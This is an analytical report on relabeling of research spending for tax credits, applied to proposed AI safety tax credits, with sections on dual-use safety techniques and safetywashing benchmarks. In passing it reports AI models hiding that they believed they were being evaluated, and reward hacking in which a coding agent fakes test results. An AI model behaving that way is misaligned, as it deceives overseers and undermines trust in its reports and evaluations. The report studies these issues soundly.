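Reported research more than doubled at companies below the limit, and patents rose by about 60%. The rise in patents was still significant when the researchers weighted them by quality, using measures such as later citations and the number of countries where a patent gave protection. Patents also increased at other companies working on similar technologies, which relabeling could hardly cause. In the published version, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) report that the effects lasted up to seven years.

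*Innovation output* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, reports a gap in patent filings of only about 5%. That is hard to reconcile with the article's abstract, which rules out an increase in patents of less than 2% for each 1% cut in the cost of research. The reform cut that cost by about a fifth for newly eligible companies, so the abstract implies at least 40% more patents.

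A 60% rise in patents doesn't show how much of a reported doubling in research spending was real. *From Imitation to Innovation* (König, Song and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates suggesting that, for American and European firms, 1% more research brings 0.6% to 1% more patents. At the lower figure, real research would have to more than double to raise patents by 60%, so none of the reported increase could be relabeled spending. At the higher figure, it would have to rise by only 60%, so about 40% of the reported increase could be relabeled.

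A company short of cash might relabel office costs as research and spend the tax relief on a real project. Its patents would then rise even though part of its claim was false. This matters for the British result because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that financially constrained companies accounted for the large effects. In industries that rarely patent, such as much of software, the patent test may miss real research altogether.

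### Whether other spending falls

Chen and colleagues found relabeling in China by looking for a drop in overhead at the tax thresholds. Guceri and Liu (2017), in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, tried a similar test on the 2008 British reform. They compared how spending changed at 247 companies that the reform moved into the small-firm scheme and at 335 that remained outside it.

Research spending rose by about 26% more in the first group. If those companies had relabeled other costs as research, their investment in equipment or other running costs should have fallen relative to the second group. Investment fell by an estimated 0.126 (standard error 0.103), and the ratio of other costs to sales rose by 0.074 (standard error 0.076), although the accompanying text describes both changes as negative. Neither change differs significantly from zero, and Guceri and Liu concluded that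 companies did not systematically relabel.

The cost test was too weak to support that conclusion. For a company with sales of £40 million, £1 million of research spending and £36 million of other costs, a 26% rise in research spending is £260,000. If the whole increase were relabeled spending, other costs would fall by only 0.7% and their ratio to sales by 0.0065. Either change is less than a tenth of the corresponding standard error, so the test would almost certainly have missed it. Chen and colleagues could detect a small drop because they had far more firms and a narrower category of costs.

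Guceri and Liu also could not check whether companies had reclassified non-qualifying research as qualifying, because British law prevented them from matching tax returns to the national research survey. Their sample contained only companies that did research both before and after the reform, so it left out first-time claimants, who had especially high error rates in the later random audits.

Economists also look at which kind of research spending rises. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found that after Canada widened access to its credit for small private firms in 2004, research spending at eligible firms rose by 17%, and contract research responded more strongly than research wages. A firm can relabel a manager's hours without involving anyone else, but a payment to an outside laboratory comes with a contract that describes the work. If relabeling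 had caused most of the increase, wages should have responded more. But a firm can sign a contract more quickly than it can hire a scientist, so a real increase in research could produce the same pattern.

### Research in the tax return and in the accounts

A company may report its research spending to both the tax authority and its investors. If the tax figure jumps after the government raises the research credit but the investor figure doesn't, the company may have relabeled other costs as research. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019) examines such strategic classification under the US research credit.

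The research spending a company reports to investors can also differ legitimately from the amount it claims for the American credit, because the credit excludes some genuine research. Qualifying spending is typically 50% to 73% of a company's total research, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A company that reports $200 million of research to investors and claims $100 million could therefore relabel another $46 million as qualifying and stay within the usual range.

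In 1989 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, compared tax data with published accounts for 219 corporations that had complete records from 1980 to 1985. Research spending grew at significantly different rates in the two sources, enough to change the agency's estimate of how much the research tax credit was worth to firms. A study's conclusions can therefore depend on which figures it uses, though the difference doesn't prove relabeling.

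A company can also inflate both figures. Shen (2013) notes that investors value a dollar of research more highly than a dollar of other operating expense, which gives managers a reason to classify ordinary costs as research in their accounts. If the company uses the same inflated figure in its tax claim, economists cannot detect the relabeling by comparing the two. The method works best when a company has opposing incentives in the two reports.

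### Asking managers

The American economist Edwin Mansfield asked a stratified random sample of 110 firms whether the US research tax credit had increased their research in its first years, 1981 to 1983. From the survey results, published in 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment calculates that the credit produced 30 to 60 cents of extra research for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Of the five later studies for which it gives a comparable figure, four found between $1.30 and $2.00.

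Relabeling could explain the gap, since managers may have described the research they actually added, while the later studies measured what firms reported. But firms also needed time to learn about the credit. Hall and van Reenen describe a re-estimate by Hall, using published accounts for 1981 and 1982 alone, which implied that the credit had raised research by 2.1% and 2.3% in those years, close to the small increases in the surveys. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from timing and the weak design of the early credit.

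Managers can also mislead a researcher without lying. Hall and van Reenen observe that people in surveys tend to credit their firm's success, or their own, to brilliance rather than to circumstances such as tax policy. A manager who has relabeled costs has good reason not to mention it. A researcher who interviews a dozen firms also can't tell which of their practices are common.

Interviews are more useful for learning how firms relabel spending than for measuring how much they relabel. For example, Chinese officials and executives told Chen and colleagues that administrative expenses were a source of relabeled spending.

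### Inferring fake research from weak productivity

If a firm reports research every year but its productivity grows no faster than that of firms reporting none, it may have done poor research or none at all. König and colleagues applied this reasoning to Chinese manufacturers from 2007 to 2012. In their model, a firm becomes more productive either by copying better firms or by paying for its own research. In one version, some firms can falsely report research and collect subsidies without being punished. They looked for the share of such firms that best matched the data on firms' reported research and productivity growth.

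The model fit best with 9.9% of all firms faking research. In a later article for general readers, *Innovation versus imitation* (2022), König and colleagues call this share moderate. But only about 15% of firms reported any research, so roughly two thirds of those were faking it in this version of the model. The remaining firms' estimated average chance of research success is then about 12% a year instead of 6%.

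A version with no faking fits the data almost as well. In that version, the government makes research cheaper for less productive firms, so many of them do real research with little result. Both versions have the same effective number of parameters, and their measures of fit are 0.362 with faking and 0.368 without, where lower is better. When the researchers resampled their data, neither version consistently fitted better. The data are therefore compatible both with two thirds of reporting firms faking and with none faking. The standard error of half a percentage point on the 9.9% doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the researchers calculated it only from the resamples in which the version with faking gave a share above zero.

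Productivity growth is also a noisy signal. In the simplest version of the model, measurement error accounts for 92% of the variation in productivity growth between firms. Chen and colleagues attribute the seemingly low return on Chinese research to relabeling, which favours the version of the model that includes faking. But König and colleagues found that firms reporting research were more likely to patent in later years, so a good part of the spending was real.

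In an older and simpler approach, economists use firms' responses to ordinary price changes to predict how much real research a credit should bring. If a 1% fall in the price of research raises spending by 0.5%, a credit that cuts the price by 10% should raise research by 5%. If firms report an 8% rise, the extra three percentage points may be relabeling. Hall and van Reenen warn that the estimates of price response behind such predictions come from a very small sample of manufacturers or from industry data of the 1950s and 1960s.

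### Screening the text of claims

British companies must now submit project descriptions, which the tax authority could screen by computer. A program could learn from audited claims which descriptions tend to accompany incorrect claims, then flag new claims for closer review.

Software trained to detect relabeled spending needs examples from claims that officials chose at random to audit. If it learns only from claims that looked suspicious to auditors, it will tend to flag the same kinds of claims and miss whatever they miss. Random audits are expensive, so there are few examples, only 334 in the latest British audit programme.

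The program also makes many errors. Suppose 330 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the program correctly classifies 80% of both the wrong claims and the good ones. It flags 264 wrong claims and 134 good ones, so about a third of the companies it sends to auditors have done nothing wrong. It misses the other 66 wrong claims.

Once advisers know which phrases attract attention, they can avoid them, and a language model can write a fluent account of technical uncertainty for almost any project. A project description also gives little evidence of how much work was done. A company may describe a real project accurately but claim twice as many hours as its engineers worked on it.

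### Why the estimates disagree

*A Study on R&D Tax Incentives* (2014), a survey covering the European Union and several other countries, found that estimates of the amount of research that tax credits generate vary widely and are often not comparable, because researchers use different methods. Estimates of relabeling have the same problem.

| Firms studied | What the researchers measured | Result |
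|---|---|---|
| Large Chinese manufacturers that moved up to a tax threshold, 2008–11 (Chen and colleagues) | Relabeled share of reported research spending | 24.2% |
| Chinese manufacturers, 2007–12 (König and colleagues) | Share of firms reporting research that fake it | About two thirds, or none |
| British companies newly in the small-firm scheme, from 2008 (Guceri and Liu) | Fall in other spending | None detected |
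| Claims in the British small-firm scheme, 2021–22 (random audits) | Share of value wrongly claimed for any reason | 25.8% |

The reward for relabeling also differs. After the 2008 reform, a British company paying tax at 28% saved 21 pence for each pound it relabeled in the small-firm scheme. The Chinese manufacturer in the earlier example saved 83 fen for each yuan, about four times as much. In the simple model of the firm's choice, that difference alone would make the Chinese firm's relabeling about four times as large.

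Enforcement also differs between countries. Chen and colleagues think that research incentives may cost more in emerging economies, where governments enforce corporate taxes imperfectly. Company size matters too, partly because of enforcement. In Britain, large claims had much lower error rates than small ones. The companies near the €86 million limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied were among the largest in the small-firm scheme, so their rise in patents doesn't conflict with the high error rates that auditors later found among tiny claimants.

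Studies that find little relabeling are as useful as those that find a lot, provided their tests could have detected it. A government that read only about the Chinese thresholds might expect every subsidy to lose a quarter of its money to relabeling. If it also knew where firms relabeled little, it could ask what those places did differently, such as paying a lower rate or auditing more claims. But a finding of no relabeling means little unless the researchers say how much their test would have caught. By that standard, a government can learn very little from Guceri and Liu's cost test, and more from the patent evidence on the same reform.

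### Applying the methods to a few AI developers

Most of these methods need data on hundreds or thousands of firms. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a national safety subsidy would probably reach all of them, leaving no similar unsubsidized company for comparison. Economists would instead have to use data from inside each developer, on its many projects, employees and computing jobs.

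An outcome test would need a measure of safety in place of patents. Outside testers would have to set it before the subsidy began and do the testing themselves, and the measure should improve with safety work but not with capabilities work. Such a measure is hard to find because a larger model may refuse dangerous requests more reliably just by understanding them better, so its score would rise even if the developer spent nothing more on safety.

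To test whether other spending fell, officials would need each developer's computing use by project for several years before the subsidy. Even with those records, rapid growth would hide much of the relabeling. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute in one year, including $200 million on safety, and $20 billion the next year, when it claims $600 million for safety. If $200 million of that claim is relabeled, its other compute spending appears as $19.4 billion instead of $19.6 billion, a difference of 1% in a budget that has just doubled. Officials could only find the relabeled $200 million by tracing individual projects from one category to another.

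To check a developer's subsidy claims against a second record, officials would need one written for readers who don't reward safety spending. Public safety reports are a poor choice because a developer wants both the public and the subsidy office to see a large figure. Internal budget requests and investor presentations are better. If a team requested chips to make a coding product more reliable, and the company later claimed the same chips as safety research, officials could ask about the discrepancy.

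Five companies are too few to survey for a meaningful average, but several hundred of their engineers might be enough. Researchers could ask each engineer what she worked on last month and compare the answers with what her company claimed as research. They would need to protect her identity, which is difficult if only three people worked on a project, and to get access without letting the employer choose whom they interview.

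The structural approach is the least promising. König and colleagues had several years of data on Chinese manufacturers and still could not distinguish widespread faking from no faking. With five developers, each using different methods and improving for many reasons at once, a model could fit the data while assuming almost any share of relabeling.

There would be too few AI safety claims to train a text-screening program, but specialists could read them all in full. A program might still help sort the thousands of computing jobs behind each claim. Officials would first have to draw a random sample of jobs and have experts classify them. If experts rejected 60 of 300 sampled safety jobs, the estimated error rate would be 20%, give or take about five percentage points. Officials would also have to weight the jobs by cost, because one misclassified training run could cost more than all the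 other jobs combined.

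## Proposed AI safety tax credits and the ways to inflate a claim

No American company can yet claim a tax credit specifically for AI safety work. Two proposals describe how one might work. Both would pay companies according to the spending they report, which would reward relabeling.

### A 25% credit for eight kinds of research

The more specific proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. According to Axios, the group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to add the credit to that year's large tax and spending bill. A developer would receive a 25% credit on its spending in eight research areas. The first two columns of the table give the group's list. The third column lists ordinary spending that resembles each area and is not part of the proposal.

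| Research area | What the group means by it | Ordinary spending that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Oversight frameworks and risk management | Legal and compliance staff |
| AI security | Protection against attacks and unauthorised access | Company-wide IT security |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Bug fixing and launch testing |
| Bias and fairness | Ways to find and reduce discriminatory results | Adapting the product to new groups of customers |
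| AI alignment | Making AI systems fit human values | Training a model to follow instructions |
| Transparency | Ways to interpret and explain what a model does | Debugging tools |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Meeting privacy law |
| Human–AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | Interface design and customer research |

Even the group's own documents differ in how they define some areas. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's longer explanation on the group's website, describes fairness research as work to give all users comparable benefits. By that definition, teaching a voice assistant to understand more accents might qualify, though a company would also do it to win customers.

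To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on these areas than the year before and publish its findings, although it could redact them for security reasons. It would also have to maintain a public scaling policy, which explains how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years. For developers that make losses, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting them sell it.

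The group wants the credit to complement existing research incentives. If Congress let companies claim both, a company could get 14 cents under the general research credit and another 25 cents under the safety credit for each dollar of an engineer's wages. The company may already claim a capabilities researcher's pay under the general credit and have documents showing that the work was research. To claim the safety credit as well, it would only need to change its description of the research's purpose.

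### A credit with penalties attached

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, made the second proposal. They write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI companies put tens or even hundreds of dollars into capabilities for every dollar they put into safety. They want a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

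The proposed credits are modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Arbel (2026) points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they invested more of it. But the comparison is weaker when it comes to checking claims. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, notes that AI safety research lacks the clear regulatory endpoints of drug research.

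The draft proposes starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capabilities work. Narotzki lists alignment research, testing against attacks, interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs) and training staff in secure AI design. A company could claim the credit for a secure design course that it might have given most of its engineers anyway.

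A summary on Arbel's website of the draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) lists three safeguards against safety-washing: the IRS's experience with research claims, compulsory safety documentation and industry benchmarks. Arbel says the finished article also designs attestation and audit mechanisms to address the problem. Attestation usually means a qualified person formally vouches for a claim, so its value depends on who that person is and who pays them.

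The recapture rule, as Narotzki describes it, would do little against relabeling. A developer would lose its past tax benefits if its systems caused a significant safety failure, even if it had claimed them honestly. A developer that claimed its customer support budget as safety research would keep the credit unless such a failure occurred or an ordinary audit caught the false claim.

A LessWrong post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests a super-deduction instead, which would let a company deduct an extra 50% of a safety researcher's salary. At the 21% US corporate tax rate, that would save the company 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, less than half of what it could gain by relabeling the same dollar under a 25% credit. The post concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits so far.

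### No bill so far

Neither proposal appears to have become a bill by early December 2026. The 2025 tax law did not include the group's credit, though the Joint Economic Committee of Congress describes the law as favouring research, investment and start-ups in general. Lawmakers have proposed other AI tax credits, but for training workers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would give employers a credit for 30% of what they spend teaching staff about AI, up to $2,500 per employee, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

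Congress has since turned towards taxing and regulating the industry. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive proposals to tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, and the energy that data centres use. The three main bills on the most advanced AI rely on evaluations and on government power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the credit's sponsor, has also changed its emphasis, joining other organisations in a September letter that asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

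A tax incentive could still return in another form. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain will enact tax incentives before 2029 for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. A company could not get this incentive just by moving costs between accounts, because its model would have to pass the audit.

### Moderation, support and compliance

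Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on real safety work. It spends another $60 million on work that could be labeled either safety or ordinary business spending: $12 million on moderation, customer support and compliance, $8 million on launch testing and publicity, and $40 million on training its models to follow instructions better.

Many companies have a "trust and safety" department, where moderators review reported conversations, suspend accounts and pass on complaints. The work protects users, but most of it is routine and closer to the paint company's quality control than to research. An engineer in the same department who devises a new way to detect abuse may be doing research, and an accountant can then put the whole department's payroll into the claim. The accountant could also add customer support by arguing that its staff learn how people interact with AI. The general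 research credit excludes such routine work, but the group's memo lists no exclusions and leaves the definitions to the Treasury.

A company could easily claim legal work under "AI governance" or "data privacy". Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the privacy tools, bias controls, evaluations and alignment techniques that companies present as answers to public concerns also help the companies influence how the law treats them. A company with that motive would pay for the tools without a credit.

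Some of the spending may already be mandatory. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The auditors' fees would look like safety spending, but a credit on them would pay companies for something the government had already told them to do. Developers must also write the public scaling policy to qualify for the group's credit, and they could claim the cost of writing it as work on an oversight framework.

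Officials would struggle to reject such claims because people disagree about what safety includes. *Beware safety washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the example of a company that talks about safety when it means that its AI is unbiased or inoffensive. A commenter objects that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but have no agreed standard for the right approach to AI safety. An IRS examiner would also lack such a standard. The group's memo includes bias among its eight areas, so a developer could claim for much of what the post calls safety-washing without making a false statement.

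### Launch testing and publicity

Developers test a model before release, partly to find dangerous behaviour and partly to find out whether it is good enough to sell. The same test can serve both purposes, as when a team checks whether a coding assistant deletes files without permission, which is a safety problem that customers will also ask about before they buy. A developer with an $8 million launch budget could label all of it robustness research, including tests that only compare the new model's scores with a competitor's.

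The publication requirement should help here, because outsiders can read the findings and judge whether they came from research. Haykel expects it to give third parties a simple way to assess the credit. But it also gives developers a reason to count publicity as research. A claim could list the staff who write the launch announcement, design its charts and film its video as people who published safety findings. Haykel leaves the standards for publications to the authorities, so much would depend on whether they accepted a company blog post. The authorities would also need to know how much each published project cost, which neither the memo nor Haykel's explanation requires developers to disclose.

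Redaction weakens the check further. A developer has good reason to withhold details of how it got a model to help with a cyberattack. But it could use the same exception to cut its account of ordinary product testing to a paragraph that nobody can assess.

### Capabilities work booked as alignment

The largest item in the example is the $40 million spent on training models to follow instructions. A model that does what its user asks is better aligned, in one sense of the word, and is also a better product. The people who write the rules have to decide whether work with both effects should qualify. A developer can inflate its claim whatever they decide, because it chooses how to describe each project's purpose.

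Suppose the developer runs one large training job to make its model complete long office tasks without losing track of the instructions. The product team requested the chips, and sales staff have already promised the feature to customers. The invoices are all genuine, but the tax team describes the job as research on keeping AI systems faithful to human intentions, which is only partly true.

Computing makes this the quickest way to inflate a claim. Moving the $40 million training job into the safety category takes one decision and raises the claim by the same amount as adding 500 moderators who cost $80,000 each. An auditor can question the job titles and timesheets behind a payroll claim, but disputing the training job would require the original request for chips, the team's plans and enough technical knowledge to understand them.

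Test results may not show whether the spending was for safety research either. Arbel cites studies that found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. The developer could therefore accurately report that its model became safer by the usual measures after the $40 million job.

### Playing the previous year's baseline

If the developer relabels all $60 million, it reports $100 million of safety spending instead of $40 million. Its gain depends on whether the 25% credit applies to all of that spending or only to the increase over the previous year. The group's memo requires an increase but does not specify which amount the credit covers.

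Haykel's worked example suggests that the credit applies to all of a developer's qualifying spending, not only the increase over the previous year. An imaginary developer called Matrix has $40 million of qualifying spending in 2024, and he multiplies the whole amount by 25% to get $10 million. That formula creates a notch, or sudden jump in the credit, at the previous year's spending. A developer that spent $40 million last year and reports $40 million again gets nothing, but if it relabels one more dollar as qualifying spending, it gets $10 million.

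The table shows what the developer would earn under each reading over the credit's ten-year life. The developer's real safety spending is $40 million every year, including the year before the credit begins.

| Safety spending reported ($ million) | Ten-year credit if only the increase counts ($ million) | Ten-year credit if all spending counts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 every year, the true figure | 0 | 0 |
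| 100 every year | 15 | 25 |
| 40 and 100 in alternate years | 75 | 125 |
| 99.1 in the first year, then 0.1 more each year | 15 | 249 |

When only the increase in reported spending counts, the developer earns $15 million by relabeling the same work so that its total rises from $40 million to $100 million. If it keeps reporting $100 million, it earns nothing more. If it goes back to reporting $40 million, it pays no penalty and can earn another $15 million the next year by reporting $100 million again.

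When all spending counts toward the credit, the developer gains most by raising its claim slowly. It relabels $59.1 million at once and adds the last $0.9 million in nine small steps. Each step raises the claim above the previous year's figure and earns nearly $25 million.

Haykel also calls Matrix's $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of its income. Exempting $10 million of income at a 21% tax rate would save $2.1 million, so if that description is right, every amount in the table would be about a fifth as large. But the group calls the incentive a 25% tax credit in both of its documents, and a credit would normally cut the tax bill by the full $10 million.

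A developer could also lower the first baseline. No tax return records what the developer spent on safety before the credit existed, so it has some freedom to decide what counted. If it reported $39 million of safety spending for the earlier year instead of $40 million, it would earn $10 million in the first year under Haykel's formula without relabeling any later spending.

Two rules from the existing research credit would help. The first requires a firm that adds a new category of spending to its claim to adjust its baseline years to match, so a developer couldn't count customer support one year and leave it out the next. This works less well for single projects, because this year's training job is never quite the same as last year's. The second sets the baseline at half the average spending of the previous three years. With a 25% rate, the honest developer would then earn $5 million a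 year. Alternating between $40 million and $100 million would earn an average of $8.75 million, and reporting $100 million every year would earn $12.5 million. The three-year average removes the reward for switching back and forth, but the developer still gains $7.5 million a year by relabeling steadily.

### Whether a rich company would bother

Arbel accepts that officials would find it hard to distinguish safety work from capabilities work, and calls this the most serious objection to safety subsidies. He replies that companies have little reason to exploit the difficulty. The leading developers already spend all they want on capabilities, so a modest safety subsidy would not change that spending. He thinks it would be economically irrational for a company to design an elaborate scheme, and risk a scandal, to divert money it did not need.

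An AI company that inflated a safety claim would risk its reputation. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety and speak publicly when they are unhappy. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing to a safety team co-led by Jan Leike. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing at all. Researchers like him might well object if their company counted a product team's training job as safety spending. The British audits also give Arbel some support, since large businesses had much lower error rates than small ones.

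But his argument is about diverting money, which relabeling doesn't do. The developer in the example spends $40 million on safety and $60 million on other work whether or not it inflates its claim. A larger credit only reduces its tax. Even a company with no unfunded capabilities projects prefers a smaller tax bill, and can give the savings to its shareholders.

Relabeling doesn't require an elaborate scheme. The Chinese manufacturers did it with accounting entries after seeing how far they were from the threshold. An AI developer would mostly need to choose whichever of two plausible descriptions earned the larger credit. It would probably already have tax advisers preparing its general research claim, so the extra paperwork would cost little. A few million dollars may matter little to the research director who allocates the next cluster of chips, but the tax department makes the claim,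 and its job is to cut the tax bill.

OpenAI can raise enormous amounts of capital, but it is still lobbying to widen the research tax credit. It has asked the Treasury to relax the rule on rented computers so that companies could claim for computing capacity they reserve in someone else's data centre. The Bloomberg Tax opinion column *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports the request. The lobbying is open and is not evidence of relabeling. The sums are larger than in the example, since a 14% credit on $1 billion of rented computing would be worth up to $140 million.

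The threat to reputation also depends on someone finding out. Tax returns are confidential in the United States, and researchers who might object would see the published papers but not necessarily the costs behind the claim. If the IRS challenged the $40 million training job, the company could defend it as an honest disagreement about what alignment means. The threat would be much stronger if developers had to publish their claimed spending project by project, because their own engineers could recognise the work.

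Arbel's argument better answers a different worry, that a safety subsidy would speed up capabilities work. A few million dollars of tax savings would change little for a company that already funds every capabilities project it wants. The argument is less convincing for an unprofitable small developer that can't easily raise money. If the credit were refundable, as Haykel suggests, such a company would receive cash and might well spend it on a bigger model.

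Relabeling can also reduce real safety work, even when a company shifts no spending. Suppose the developer with $40 million of real safety spending wants to exceed last year's figure under Haykel's formula. It could fund $5 million of new safety research and receive a credit of $11.25 million, more than twice what the research costs. The credit gives the company a strong reason to do the research, unless it can relabel $5 million of customer support and receive the same credit without spending the extra $5 million.

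## Safety techniques that also improve the product

A developer that claims its customer support budget as safety research is relabeling it. Much of the disputed spending would be harder to judge, because the work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. For example, Anthropic's web page *Alignment* describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and how to keep them helpful, honest and harmless, and that also develops the ideal persona for Claude, the company's assistant. An accountant could in good faith claim all of the team's spending as safety research.

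Yew and Judge write that a company presenting such work as protective might be hiding its real motive (pretext), exaggerating the benefit ("washing"), or only choosing which true facts to stress (framing). They add that a technique may protect people well even when a company frames it one-sidedly. A tax official can reject a pretext or an exaggeration, but has little reason to reject a true description that leaves out the sales benefit.

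### Five techniques with two uses

Training on human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of a model's answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The method can teach a model to refuse requests for help poisoning someone. It also teaches the model to answer customers' questions, and without this training a developer would have little to sell. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how safety scores relate to general ability, describes the objection that developers have reduced "human values" to preferences about code completion, summaries and copy editing. Critics call the result "business alignment".

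Reducing a model's false statements also improves both safety and the product, since a model that invents a drug dose can injure a patient and one that invents a court ruling can lose its developer a law firm as a customer. Ren and colleagues distinguish a truthful statement, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the model "believes". Almost any improvement in a model's knowledge makes it more truthful. Getting it to admit what it doesn't know is closer to safety work, though customers want that too.

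Misuse filters look for users seeking help with a cyberattack, a weapon or some other harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the filter adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude returns the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

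If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the filter would correctly flag about 780 conversations in a million and wrongly flag 10,000. Halving the false-positive rate would save reviewers 5,000 unnecessary checks and might spare some customers unwarranted suspicion, but it wouldn't catch any more attackers. A developer could reasonably call that work filter research. Filters can also help attract customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic has released a test version of a misuse detector for companies that don't let it retain their data. The conversations stay in the customer's cloud.

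Evaluations often include red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of using an internal method to match everything that the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find. The bounty pays outsiders who report ways around Anthropic's filters, and the goal covered the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. Such testing makes an attack less likely to succeed, and it lets a developer release a stronger model with more confidence and reassure large customers.

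Interpretability research once looked far removed from any product. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has turned from fully explaining neural networks to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

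*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools, which uses two copies of a model. One copy turns the model's internal activity into a text description, the other tries to rebuild the activity from the text, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The tool can also reveal a user's gender or occupation from clues in a conversation, which might be as useful for marketing as for safety.

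Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could therefore open new markets, and some firms already sell it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents detectors for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is a safety concern that also makes the product worse, as when a coding agent fakes its test results.

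### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) of general capability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. That combination explained about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score.

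Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
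|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgement | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Which answers users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
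| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a bigger model. A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether it tracked capability. Scores on BBQ, a test for social bias, had a correlation with capability of −37% on ambiguous questions and 77% on questions whose answer was clear from the context. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second kind of question as a safety result. A law that lists "fairness research" as a qualifying category would cover work on both kinds.

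Two ways of scoring calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, also gave opposite results. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For a model that is equally confident about every answer, it reduces to

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.13, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence has a score of 0.24, none of it from miscalibration. Lower scores are better, so the first model ranks higher, although only the second is well calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

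These correlations describe benchmarks, so they can't show that a particular project did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

They describe three ways in which capabilities work comes to look like safety work. Companies label it as safety work for public relations, researchers do so to win grants, and papers by safety teams or well-known safety researchers often get the label by default, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

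### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study were far weaker than today's, and researchers have since changed their minds about what some of its benchmarks measure. Ren and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses Arena ratings as a measure of general capability, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, use GPQA the same way. A developer that improved either score could have classified the work in good faith as either safety or capabilities research.

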